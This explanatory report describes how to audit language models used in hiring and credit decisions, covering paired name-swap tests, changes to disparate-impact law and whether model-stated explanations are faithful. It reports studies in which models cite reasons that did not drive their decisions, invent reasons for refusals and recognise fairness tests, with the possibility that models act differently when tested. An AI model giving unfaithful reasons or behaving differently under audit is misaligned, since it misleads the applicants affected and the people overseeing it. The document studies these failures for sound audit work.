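Suppose a share *p* of a group's summaries is truly favourable, and the labeller is wrong at a rate *e* in both directions. The share it reports as favourable is *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*. The first part is the favourable summaries it labels correctly, and the second is the unfavourable ones it labels favourable by mistake. With a labeller that is wrong 10% of the time, two made-up cases come out like this:

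| True rates | True ratio | Reported rates | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 39% | 0.78 | 50% and 41.2% | 0.82 |
| 10% and 6% | 0.60 | 18% and 14.8% | 0.82 |

In the first case, the model narrowly fails the four-fifths rule, but the labeller's results show a narrow pass. The group with fewer favourable summaries has more unfavourable ones for the labeller to mislabel, so the errors bring the two measured rates closer together. The distortion is much larger in the second case, where favourable summaries are rare. Mislabelled summaries make up a large part of those counted as favourable, so a severe disparity produces the same ratio of 0.82. Collecting more summaries doesn't help, because the errors don't average out.

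An employer can correct for this if it knows the error rate, *e*, which it could estimate by having people label a few hundred summaries by hand and comparing their labels with the model's. The true share is then (reported share − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*). For the last group in the table, that is (14.8% − 10%) / 80%, or 6%.

This correction assumes that the labeller's error rates are the same for every group. Suppose that it recognises every favourable summary of a man but misses a quarter of the favourable summaries of women, and makes no other mistakes. If the true rate of favourable summaries were 50% for both groups, the measured rates would be 50% and 37.5%, and their ratio of 0.75 would be a false alarm. The employer has to check the error rates separately for each group, which requires much more hand labelling.

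The labeller also needs a definition of "favourable". Zollo and colleagues warn that language models used as graders can put too much weight on style and miss deeper biases. If a labeller classes both "dedicated" and "dedicated and compassionate" as favourable, but managers mostly invite the candidate described as compassionate, its labels could be accurate by its own definition and still miss the disparity in interviews.

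### Measuring the reader's decision

The most direct solution is to show the summaries to people who make hiring decisions and record which applicants they would invite to interview. This measures the outcome that matters to applicants, and nobody has to define what makes a paragraph favourable.

Disparities in the decisions people make with a model's outputs are also harder to measure than disparities in the outputs themselves. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two and point out that disparities in decisions depend on the setting and on the people involved, who differ in how sceptical they are and how much freedom they have to disagree. A result from one company's managers may not hold at another company, or even for the same company's managers next year.

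Testing also takes a lot of managers' time. If the true selection rates were 38% and 33%, a researcher using separate samples would need roughly 1,400 decisions per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing managers the same résumés under different names would reduce that number, but few employers have managers with time to read even several hundred practice summaries.

A simulated reader costs far less than real ones, and a sensible compromise would be to check its decisions against theirs. The employer could ask its managers to decide on a few hundred summaries and see whether the simulated reader makes similar choices and uses a similar threshold. The threshold of 9 in the experiment by Zollo and colleagues was a setting in a simulation, and a threshold of 8 might have produced a different gap.

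Records of real interviews cost almost nothing, but real applicants differ in their qualifications as well as their group. An employer that finds a gap between groups in those records can't easily tell how much of it comes from the writing and how much from the résumés. Experiments that change only the signals of identity avoid this problem.

### When the model does give a score

Employers don't need any of these repairs if they have the model return a number. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* is a good example of a standard audit of language models. The researchers removed names and contact details from real résumés and asked nine general-purpose models to rate each candidate's fit for a job. They counted anyone at or above a model's median score as selected, then computed impact ratios using self-reported race and gender.

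Eight of the nine models failed the four-fifths rule on race, with lowest ratios ranging from 0.640 for o3-mini to 0.786 for o4-mini. DeepSeek R1 narrowly passed at 0.809. All nine failed on combinations of race and gender. Match Score, the purpose-built hiring model, passed every comparison and predicted more accurately which candidates had succeeded.

All four researchers worked for Eightfold, which makes Match Score, and the data came from the company's own bias audit. If recruiters had seen Match Score ratings when they chose whom to interview, the accuracy comparison would favour the product. Some of the failures are uncertain. GPT-4o's lowest ratio, 0.774, was for Native American candidates, and the margin of error of 0.071 extends well above 0.8. But the method is clear enough for critics to raise these objections and for another auditor to repeat the test with different data.

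The median is a lenient threshold for a job with hundreds of applicants. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. If the employer selects everyone above the higher group's median, the selection rates are 50% and 42%, a ratio of 0.84. If it selects only people above that group's 95th percentile, the rates are 5% and about 3.25%, and the ratio drops to 0.65. Auditors should therefore use the employer's actual threshold.

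The prompt also asked the models to explain their reasoning step by step, but the audit counted only the scores. If an employer showed its managers both the scores and the explanations, the explanations could influence the managers differently for different groups even if the models passed the audit.

### How an average can hide a disparity

Even with scores, an audit can pass a tool that disadvantages a group in particular jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* reports an overall impact ratio of about 0.90 for pymetrics, based on about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. When the researchers tested each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions, which received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. They found adverse impact against Asian applicants in 5.32% of positions, which received 14.74% of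 all applications from Asian applicants.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains the effect with a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. With made-up numbers, suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for each kind of job:

| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Black applicants' selection rate divided by white applicants' |
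|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 | 50 | 1.40 |
| Finance | 30 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

An auditor who saw only the bottom row would find no disparity. Averages can mislead even within one type of work. Across the pymetrics positions in computing and mathematics, Black applicants had an overall ratio of 0.809, just above the threshold, but 15 of the 48 positions failed when the researchers tested them individually. Eight still failed after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

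The finding is fairly robust. The researchers counted a position as failing only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant, and they corrected their main figures for multiple tests. They think they undercounted, because about 60% of applicants didn't report their race and they left out positions with too few who did. They can't say whether any employer broke the law, because they had no data on how well the scores predicted job performance.

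The remedy is simple because US guidelines already call for testing by job. But the researchers note that New York City's guidance lets a vendor pool data from several employers, and the city's sample calculation appears to merge all of it. An employer could therefore publish a passing audit based mostly on other companies' jobs. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, said that the hiring firm faces the legal risk rather than the vendor (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

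The pymetrics models scored people on online games and wrote no prose, so the study doesn't show how often language models have the same problem. But it does show how much data an audit by position needs, since it included a position only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race. An employer that labels summaries would have to divide them by position and group, and would soon have too few in each cell to measure disparities, let alone the labeller's errors.

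Scores also let the researchers test what would have happened if people had applied almost everywhere. They asked pymetrics to evaluate 1,000 random applicants with 495 of its models and got results for 939. Each of the 939 received recommendations from at least 52 models, although many people in the full data had been rejected everywhere they applied. The test worked because the same gameplay always produces the same score. With a language model, the researchers would have had to generate several summaries per applicant for each job and find people to read them all.

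### Where US disparate-impact law stands

Federal agencies are abandoning disparate-impact liability for reasons unrelated to language models. Executive Order 14281, of 23 April 2025, rejected it, and most of the important changes have come in 2026. The loss of the old rules and the lack of a way to compute an impact ratio on paragraphs are separate problems, and solving one would not solve the other.

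In June 2026, the Justice Department announced that it had found the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. According to its opinion, the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. The opinion would let an employer defend a hiring practice by showing that it is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs would have to prove that a specific practice directly caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results.

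Those burdens would be especially heavy for someone challenging a written judgment. An applicant would have to show that the summaries, rather than the manager's reading of them, caused the gap. To offer an alternative, she might need to run another model on the employer's résumés, which applicants don't have. Zollo and colleagues made a similar comparison between Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B.

The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, and is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that it does not end private lawsuits or claims under state law. In June, Dunham reported that a federal judge in San Francisco was considering whether Workday, a large seller of hiring software, could be liable under California law for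 how its algorithms screen applicants.

The EEOC has nevertheless sent a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. It has also voted to propose that employers no longer have to report the demographics of their workforces, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. Ending those reports would make disparities harder to find, whether or not the law prohibits them.

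The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on 21 July, removed the "effects test" that had been in the lending regulation since 1977. The Bureau now maintains that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may disagree, because the rule is the agency's interpretation of a statute that Congress has not changed.

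Disparate-impact claims have a firmer basis in housing law. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act permits them, and an agency cannot overturn that decision by rewriting its own rules. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the department rescinded its disparate-impact standard for schools in July. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped bringing disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

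Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes how the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for disparities. An employer that stops testing may be unprepared for a private or state lawsuit, but one that tests and then adjusts its process to improve a group's numbers may be accused of disparate treatment.

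Disparate treatment remains illegal, and it may be the more useful doctrine for language models. In the résumé-summary experiment, the four versions of each résumé differed only in the name and email address. If an employer's model reliably wrote weaker summaries for Hispanic names, an applicant could argue disparate treatment based on apparent ethnicity without calculating an impact ratio. She would still have to persuade a court that the employer was responsible for a difference it never asked for and may not have noticed.

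## Paired-profile tests of the whole pipeline

If an applicant suspects that a model writes weaker summaries for Hispanic names, a paired-profile test can provide evidence that the name made the difference. The tester submits the same case twice, changing only a signal of group membership such as the name, and compares the final outcomes. The tester doesn't have to score the summaries, so the test works on a formula, a model that writes a summary, and a process in which a manager reads the summary and decides.

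Researchers developed the method to test human employers, sending fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent identity and counting the replies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites one such experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. The method is much easier to use on language models. A manager who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice, but an employer can give a model each version in a separate session.

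### Running the test

The payroll employer would start with real résumés from past applicants. A name is most likely to change the outcome for a borderline applicant, so the test measures the employer's actual gap only if its mix of strong, weak and borderline résumés resembles the mix among the employer's real applicants.

Next, the employer changes only the name and whatever depends on it, such as the email address. Keita and colleagues ran an automatic check that rejected any difference between versions other than the cues they had inserted. They also used at least 670 distinct full names per group, so that no single name could drive the results.

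Each résumé has to appear under names from both groups, but this is easy to get wrong. In a side test for *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) reworded their instructions, and with one wording Black names averaged 3.01 on a five-point scale while white names averaged 3.43. Their schedule had accidentally paired the Black names with weaker applications. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the gap nearly disappeared.

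The employer then runs each version through the whole pipeline several times, with the same prompt, settings and threshold it uses in real hiring. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) made 20 calls per résumé even with randomness set to zero, because a model's answers can still vary. If managers make the final decision, the employer should randomly assign the two versions to different managers. If the system ranks applicants against each other, the employer should change one name at a time and leave the rest of the pool unchanged.

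### Counting the flips

Suppose the employer runs 1,000 résumés once under a name from group A and once under a name from group B:

| | Interview as B | No interview as B |
|---|---|---|
| Interview as A | 340 | 60 |
| No interview as A | 35 | 565 |

Both profiles got the same outcome in 905 of the 1,000 pairs. The group B profile got the worse outcome in 60 pairs and the group A profile in 35, so the net gap is (60 − 35) / 1,000, or 2.5 percentage points.

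If names had no effect, each of the 95 flips would be equally likely to go either way. The usual test, McNemar's, divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum. Here that gives 25 / √95, a z-value of about 2.6, which is above the 1.96 threshold for significance at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 4.4 points.

An ordinary audit would probably miss this gap. The selection rates are 40% and 37.5%, so the impact ratio is 0.94 and the employer easily passes the four-fifths rule. If the same rates came from two separate groups of 1,000 applicants, the z-value would be only about 1.1. The paired test is more sensitive because both versions of a résumé have the same qualifications, so differences in qualifications can't add noise to the comparison.

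When the employer runs each version several times, it first calculates how often each version gets an interview. If a résumé gets an interview in 14 of 20 runs under one name and 10 of 20 under the other, its difference is 20 percentage points. The net gap is the average difference across all the résumés, and the margin of error depends on how much the differences vary from résumé to résumé.

### Separating the name from chance

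The name swap changed the outcome for 9.5% of the résumés, almost four times the net gap. But some of those changes would have happened anyway because of randomness in the model. To find out how many, the employer also has to run each résumé twice under the *same* name.

Suppose these reruns disagree 6% of the time. The remaining 3.5 points come from the names, but the names may have affected more than 3.5% of applicants. If an applicant's chance of an interview is *p* under one name and *q* under the other, changing the name raises the rate of disagreement by (*p* − *q*)². A fall from 70% to 50% adds only 4 points, because the two outcomes would often have differed by luck anyway. The 3.5 points could mean that the name entirely decided the outcome for 3.5% of applicants, or that it moved the chances of 14% of them by 50 points. The employer can tell these cases apart only by running each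 résumé many times.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, included such a baseline in a test of résumé summaries. They had four models write nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés, with each résumé appearing under eight names, and repeated every request with the name unchanged. The factual sentences were largely stable. Average length differed by less than one word between groups, and average tone barely differed. But the wording varied more between names than between reruns, and differences in how the models evaluated candidates were concentrated in a few extreme cases.

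When another language model made hiring decisions from these summaries, the researchers found what they call "symmetric instability". The name changed how the model evaluated individual candidates without consistently favouring any group. In the employer's test, this would look like 48 flips one way and 47 the other. The net gap would be almost zero, even though an applicant could still lose an interview because of her name. An employer should therefore report the flip rate and the same-name baseline along with the net gap.

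### Gaps that appear in realistic prompts

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) showed that a model can pass a simple paired test and fail a more realistic one. The researchers told models not to discriminate, gave them résumés with different names, and asked whether to interview each candidate. In the simple test, four open models had racial gaps of less than two points. When the researchers added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page, one model's gap, that of Mistral Small 24B, grew from two points to 11.

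Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points across the tests, always in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained when they deleted it. An employer whose model behaved this way could face a disparate treatment claim from white or male applicants.

They also have good evidence that the models were responding to race and not to a quirk of the names. They used a separate set of synthetic examples to find the pattern in each open model's internal activity that distinguished Black from white candidates. Adjusting that pattern to a neutral midpoint while the model read a résumé brought the gaps below 2.5 points. This also worked when the only signal of race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college. Outside auditors usually can't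 make this adjustment because it requires access to the model's internals.

### Signals that survive anonymisation

Deleting names from résumés does not remove every signal of ethnicity or gender. *Small Changes, Big Impact* tested 18 models on 4,100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. The researchers added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. The models could identify the intended ethnicity almost perfectly, mostly from the languages. When they scored the résumés, Chinese and Caucasian men generally did best and Malay and Indian women worst.

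On average, a group reached the top score in only about 30% of jobs, rather than tying for it in every job, and the rates of the best and worst groups differed by about six percentage points. Small details irrelevant to the job changed scores a great deal, but most of that change did not consistently favor one group. The markers might also have been legitimately useful to a recruiter, since a robotics club could suggest technical ability. But when the researchers changed only the language, the version associated with Chinese applicants still won most often in all four models.

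The researchers also asked the models to explain each decision in two or three sentences before giving it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the groups that fared best and worst rose from 0.063 to 0.072 when models scored résumés, and from 0.065 to 0.072 when they compared two at a time. This is weak evidence that explanations make bias worse, because some models improved, others deteriorated, and none of the four statistical tests of direction was significant. But the results suggest that employers shouldn't rely on explanations to reduce bias.

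### Two audits from November 2026

Keita and colleagues gave five models twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés and asked for salary estimates. The models estimated higher average salaries for the male versions whether they were told to act as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert with fairness training. The gaps ranged from 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715.

However, the male and female versions differed in descriptive wording as well as in name, honorific and pronouns. A man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic", because the researchers wanted to imitate how people often describe men and women. They then separated the two influences on 300 résumés by also pairing male names with the female wording and female names with the male wording. The male-coded wording raised salaries in all eight combinations of model and role, while the male name line did so in only four,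 where it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

A test that changes several cues at once is more realistic, but it can't show which cue was responsible for the result. This matters when the result is used as evidence of discrimination. A model that gives a higher salary to a "technical lead" than to a "people manager" may be reacting to the job description, and an employer could defend that more easily than a lower salary for a profile that uses "Mrs".

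Roy and colleagues audited four open-weight models across 14 jobs in India. They added names to résumés and compared surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have constitutional protection, with other surnames. They found no significant overall effect on scores or shortlisting, but individual scores could still differ widely. For one software résumé, GPT-OSS-120B gave both Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy 85. After the researchers removed two qualifications, it gave Nadar 55 and Duraisamy 78.

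Some large differences also favoured surnames from the protected groups. The researchers chose these examples after seeing the results, and some extreme pairs would appear by chance among 80 surnames per résumé. In a parallel test of names common among US racial and ethnic groups, they found 29 significant differences between groups for Nemotron-3-Ultra and none for the other three models.

### Why the results conflict

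Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They made 36 planned comparisons of demographic groups and found no statistically significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. These results don't establish that newer models have solved the problem.

The results depend on the model. For race, Keita and colleagues found 19 significant differences out of 30 for GPT-3.5 in the ordinary recruiter's role, and none for Llama. Vohra and Ravikiran note that *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that the direction of bias reversed between older and newer models. A result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next. Most of the models that Keita and colleagues tested were old by November 2026, and GPT-3.5 had been retired.

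The prompt matters just as much. Karvonen and Marks found that asking three leading models to reason before answering removed a racial gap of 6 to 9 points, but a gap returned when they added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts and mostly switched reasoning off, so their result can't rule out the kind of bias that appeared only when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details. The older result also doesn't show that the newer models have that bias.

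A yes-or-no answer can also hide a difference in scores. In the tests by Roy and colleagues, removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted every version when asked to shortlist or reject. If that change didn't affect the yes-or-no answer, a smaller effect from the applicant's name probably wouldn't either. An employer that ranked applicants by score could therefore have a disparity that the yes-or-no test missed.

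In side-by-side comparisons, the order of the résumés also affects the result. All four models in that audit chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Vohra and Ravikiran found the opposite preference in rankings of four, where the first candidate gained 0.11 places on average. That effect was at least comparable to any demographic effect they measured. Unless testers rotate the order, they can mistake an effect of position for an effect of race.

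A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a disparity. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in their triage data and ran their usual analysis. It estimated a planted effect of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect effects of 0.05 or 0.10. An employer can run the same check by marking down a known share of one group's results and testing whether its analysis detects the change.

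These experiments used different models, prompts and outcomes, so an employer can't get a general bias rate for language models from any of them. They are much more useful as designs that the employer can apply to its own system and repeat whenever it changes the model or prompt.

### Testing a closed system from outside

Testing both profiles in 1,000 pairs five times each takes 10,000 runs. An employer can often afford this for its own system, but an outside auditor of a closed system may have to pay for every query, work within usage limits and find realistic résumés that it can lawfully use.

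*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of queries by choosing which cases to test. The auditor starts with a few cases and records the system's scores, then trains two small models that roughly reproduce them. One model makes the disparity between groups as large as the recorded scores allow, and the other makes it as small as they allow, so the true disparity should lie between the two. The auditor next queries the cases where the two models' scores differ most, because the results will rule out the most possibilities, and repeats the process until the range is narrow enough.

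On a comment-moderation system with a bias that the researchers had built in, the method needed an average of 144 queries to estimate the disparity to within 0.02, while ordinary sampling balanced by group needed 5,956. The reduction was smaller on GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, when it had to identify people's occupations from their biographies. There the method needed 340 queries and ordinary sampling needed 1,748. When the researchers accepted an error of 0.05, the two methods needed 148 and 212 queries.

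The method measures whether a system ranks cases more accurately for one group than for another, so the auditor needs numerical scores and the correct answers. A paragraph about a payroll clerk includes no score and no correct answer. An auditor could create a score by running each résumé through the pipeline 20 times and counting how often it results in an interview, but that would use up much of the saving.

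Several organisations that each hold some relevant cases can also audit a model together without showing one another those cases. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose a system in which each auditor queries the model with its own cases and shares four counts: how many people it tested from each of two groups, and how many in each group got a positive decision. Adding up the counts gives the same result as pooling the cases. Averaging the gaps each auditor found between the two groups' rates of positive decisions could give a different result, because one auditor might have tested mostly men and another mostly women.

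A dishonest auditor could invent its counts. In one simulation with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones were enough to make a gap of 23 points look acceptable. Auditors therefore report in rounds, with a fixed number of queries in each. An honest auditor draws from the same cases every time, so its results stay fairly consistent. An auditor that keeps adjusting its counts to cancel out the others' findings becomes inconsistent with its own earlier reports, and the others give its reports less weight. This prevented clearly unfair models from passing even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, although models close to the threshold were harder to judge.

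The system assumes that dishonest auditors don't coordinate with each other and that the company can't recognise audit queries. It also compares groups of different people and needs a yes-or-no outcome. Paired tests could use the same arrangement, because their estimator needs only the number of pairs and the number of flips in each direction. Nobody appears to have tested whether the defence against false reports would work as well on these counts.

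### What a name swap can't detect

A paired-profile test detects only treatment that depends on the signal the tester changed, so it can't detect disparate impact from neutral criteria. Suppose the payroll employer's model rejects everyone with a career break of more than six months and accepts everyone else, and 30% of women but only 10% of men have had such a break. The selection rates are 70% for women and 90% for men, an impact ratio of 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule. But changing Maria to Mark leaves the career break on the résumé, so the model rejects both versions and the test would find no flips.

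An employer that wants to know about both forms of discrimination therefore still needs group statistics on its real applicants. In this example, the large group gap and the absence of flips would together suggest that the gap comes from something in the résumés themselves. The employer could then ask whether long breaks have anything to do with payroll work.

A paired test that changes only the applicant's name would also miss a penalty for writing style. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, rewrote student answers in informal English or with phrasing typical of non-native speakers, then told two models to grade only the content and ignore style. On essays, the models still took off 1.9 and 1.2 points out of ten for informal language, and 1.35 and 0.9 for non-native phrasing. They took off very little in mathematics and programming. There were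 only 20 essays, and some of the penalty may reflect meaning lost in the rewriting. Still, a cover letter is more like an essay than a mathematics or programming answer, so it may receive a similar penalty.

Names are also imperfect signals. They can suggest class, age or nationality as well as race, and *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name "rarely points to one clean attribute". A model may also miss the signal. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the groups in their résumés, the models recognised the Asian, Black, Hispanic and Arab versions almost every time, but the white versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. A small gap might therefore mean that the model ignores ethnicity, or that it didn't connect the name with one. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated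 Hiring* (2026) points out that even a clear flip shows influence within the model, not causation in the wider world.

Finally, a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four copies of the same application under names suggesting different races, then asked in a separate session what the request was for. Answering in their own words, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models also always gave all four copies the same rank. But they did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and the instructions allowed ties, so the equal ranks don't prove that the models were hiding a preference.

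To make the test less obvious, the researchers mixed names across applications of different quality and balanced the combinations over many requests. The models then described only 2% of the requests as fairness tests, and none when given one application at a time. An employer can get much the same protection by mixing its test résumés into the normal flow of applications, one version at a time, as long as it ensures that no real applicant loses a place to an invented one.

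## Explanation rights when the model writes its own reasons

A rejected applicant can rarely run a paired test herself, but she may have a legal right to an explanation. A language model can write one in seconds at almost no cost. The reasons it gives will usually sound relevant to the job or the loan, whether or not they affected the outcome.

### What the law requires

US credit law requires the most detail. A lender must give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) points out that citing the lender's internal standards or policies is not specific enough under Regulation B, the federal lending regulation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that both the wording and the purposes of the rules require the reasons to reflect what the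 decision was actually based on. Researchers call this property faithfulness, the degree to which a stated explanation names the factors that changed the output.

Article 15 of the EU's GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision based solely on automated processing. The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025 in case C-203/22, which arose after an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Credit Scoring* (Mattassoglio, 2026), the customer complained that the assessment company's explanation was untruthful because it implied that the customer's credit was particularly good.

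The Court held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data. A formula, or a description of every step of the calculation, would not be intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. The word "actually" matters for language models because it rules out an explanation that is merely plausible.

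Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a high-risk system. According to Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer can easily meet the first requirement with a statement like "The system summarised your résumé for the hiring manager", which is accurate but doesn't explain why the payroll clerk did not get the job. The second requirement is harder to meet because the manager may not know which of her doubts about the clerk came from the summary.

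Colorado's new act gives the deployer 30 days after an adverse decision to send a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The applicant can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. The act does not require the notice to state the principal reasons, but anyone who conducts a human review must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output. The reviewer may therefore be entitled to know more than the applicant. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on what the notice must contain.

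### What an applicant can correct

Colorado also lets applicants correct inaccurate personal data behind an adverse decision. But the deployer need not correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". This is easy to apply to a scoring formula, where the years of experience are data and the 0.62 is a score. A written judgment mixes facts and opinions. Suppose the payroll clerk has 14 years of experience, and the model's assessment of her includes these statements:

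1. "Four years in payroll." This is a factual error, and she should be able to correct it.
2. "Light on experience for this role." This is an opinion that rests on the error. The employer could correct the number and leave the opinion standing.
3. "May not stay long." This is a prediction, so the employer need not correct it, however weak the evidence.
4. "No bookkeeping certificate." This is true, but the assessment leaves out that she halved payroll errors at her last job. She could argue that the omission makes the assessment inaccurate, and the employer could reply that choosing what to include is a matter of opinion.

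An employer could go further and call the whole paragraph a protected evaluation, a term that isn't in the act's list of definitions. A better reading would treat each factual claim as data, wherever it appears. Even then, correcting the first statement helps the clerk only if somebody reconsiders the second. The act gives her an opportunity for human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable". It would help if the employer had the model write a new assessment from the corrected facts before that review.

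### How to test a stated reason

Suppose a lender asks a language model to decide loan applications and explain each decision. The model refuses an applicant and blames her debt-to-income ratio of 44%. To test this explanation, the lender changes one thing in the application at a time, runs each version 20 times, and checks whether the explanations give the changed factor as a reason. Made-up results might look like this:

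| Version of the application | Approvals in 20 runs | Explanations citing the changed factor |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 6 | n/a |
| Debt-to-income ratio lowered to 30% | 7 | 20 |
| Personal statement rewritten in formal English | 15 | 0 |

Every explanation cited the ratio, although lowering it made almost no difference to approvals, and none mentioned formal English, which more than doubled them. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer and unsound if it cites one that did not. These explanations are both, and an applicant who trusted them would spend a year paying down debt with almost no improvement in the chance of approval.

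The test in the table checks whether a factor was necessary, meaning that changing it would change the decision. A lender can also test whether the factor was sufficient by keeping it and blanking out the other information to see whether the refusal stands. The two tests can give different results. If an applicant fails on two grounds and either alone would lead to refusal, each ground is sufficient but neither is necessary.

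Choosing the principal reasons can be hard even with an ordinary credit score. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's risk only in combination. The risk is in log-odds, a scale on which separate effects add up:

| Problem | Share of the risk under a bank's proposed method | Reduction if the applicant fixes only this |
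|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Past delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The method splits the joint effect of 4 equally between delinquency and credit use, so a notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. Yet fixing either delinquency or credit use would help the applicant more than fixing inquiries. If her credit use figure was wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it. Both rankings describe the model accurately, but they measure different things. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who tests an explanation has to justify the choice of test by the explanation's purpose.

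### Reasons that are wrong

Some stated reasons fail much simpler checks. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), language models described adverse decisions using information about how each factor had affected the outcome. Two small models got the direction of a factor's effect right only 71% to 76% of the time. In 86% of the direction errors, they presented a factor in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. When nothing in the prompt seemed to support the refusal, a model might invent a reason. The two most expensive models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, gave the most faithful descriptions.

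Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave small open models quiz questions with a short profile of each possible answer. The models were asked to choose an answer and to say what a rejected answer's profile lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. In hiring, this would be like rejecting the clerk for having no certificate when her résumé lists one.

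Where the fact really was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. In one group of three models, this moved the choice to the rejected answer more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length (odds ratio 3.57). The difference was not significant for three other models, or for the first three when they had six options instead of four. The complaints may have influenced the choice somewhat, but the evidence is inconsistent.

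### Reasons that are missing

An omitted factor is much harder to notice, because everything in the explanation can be true. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model picked the television show *Phineas and Ferb* from a list and attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The model picked it in 30 of 30 responses when it was listed first and in 4 of 30 when it was listed last.

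*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searched systematically for factors that affected models' decisions but were often missing from their explanations. It tested seven models on 1,336 hiring cases, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. One language model proposed factors that might matter, software produced versions of each case with the factor added and removed, and another language model checked whether the explanations cited it. The paper called a factor an unverbalised bias if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions but the tested model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed between versions.

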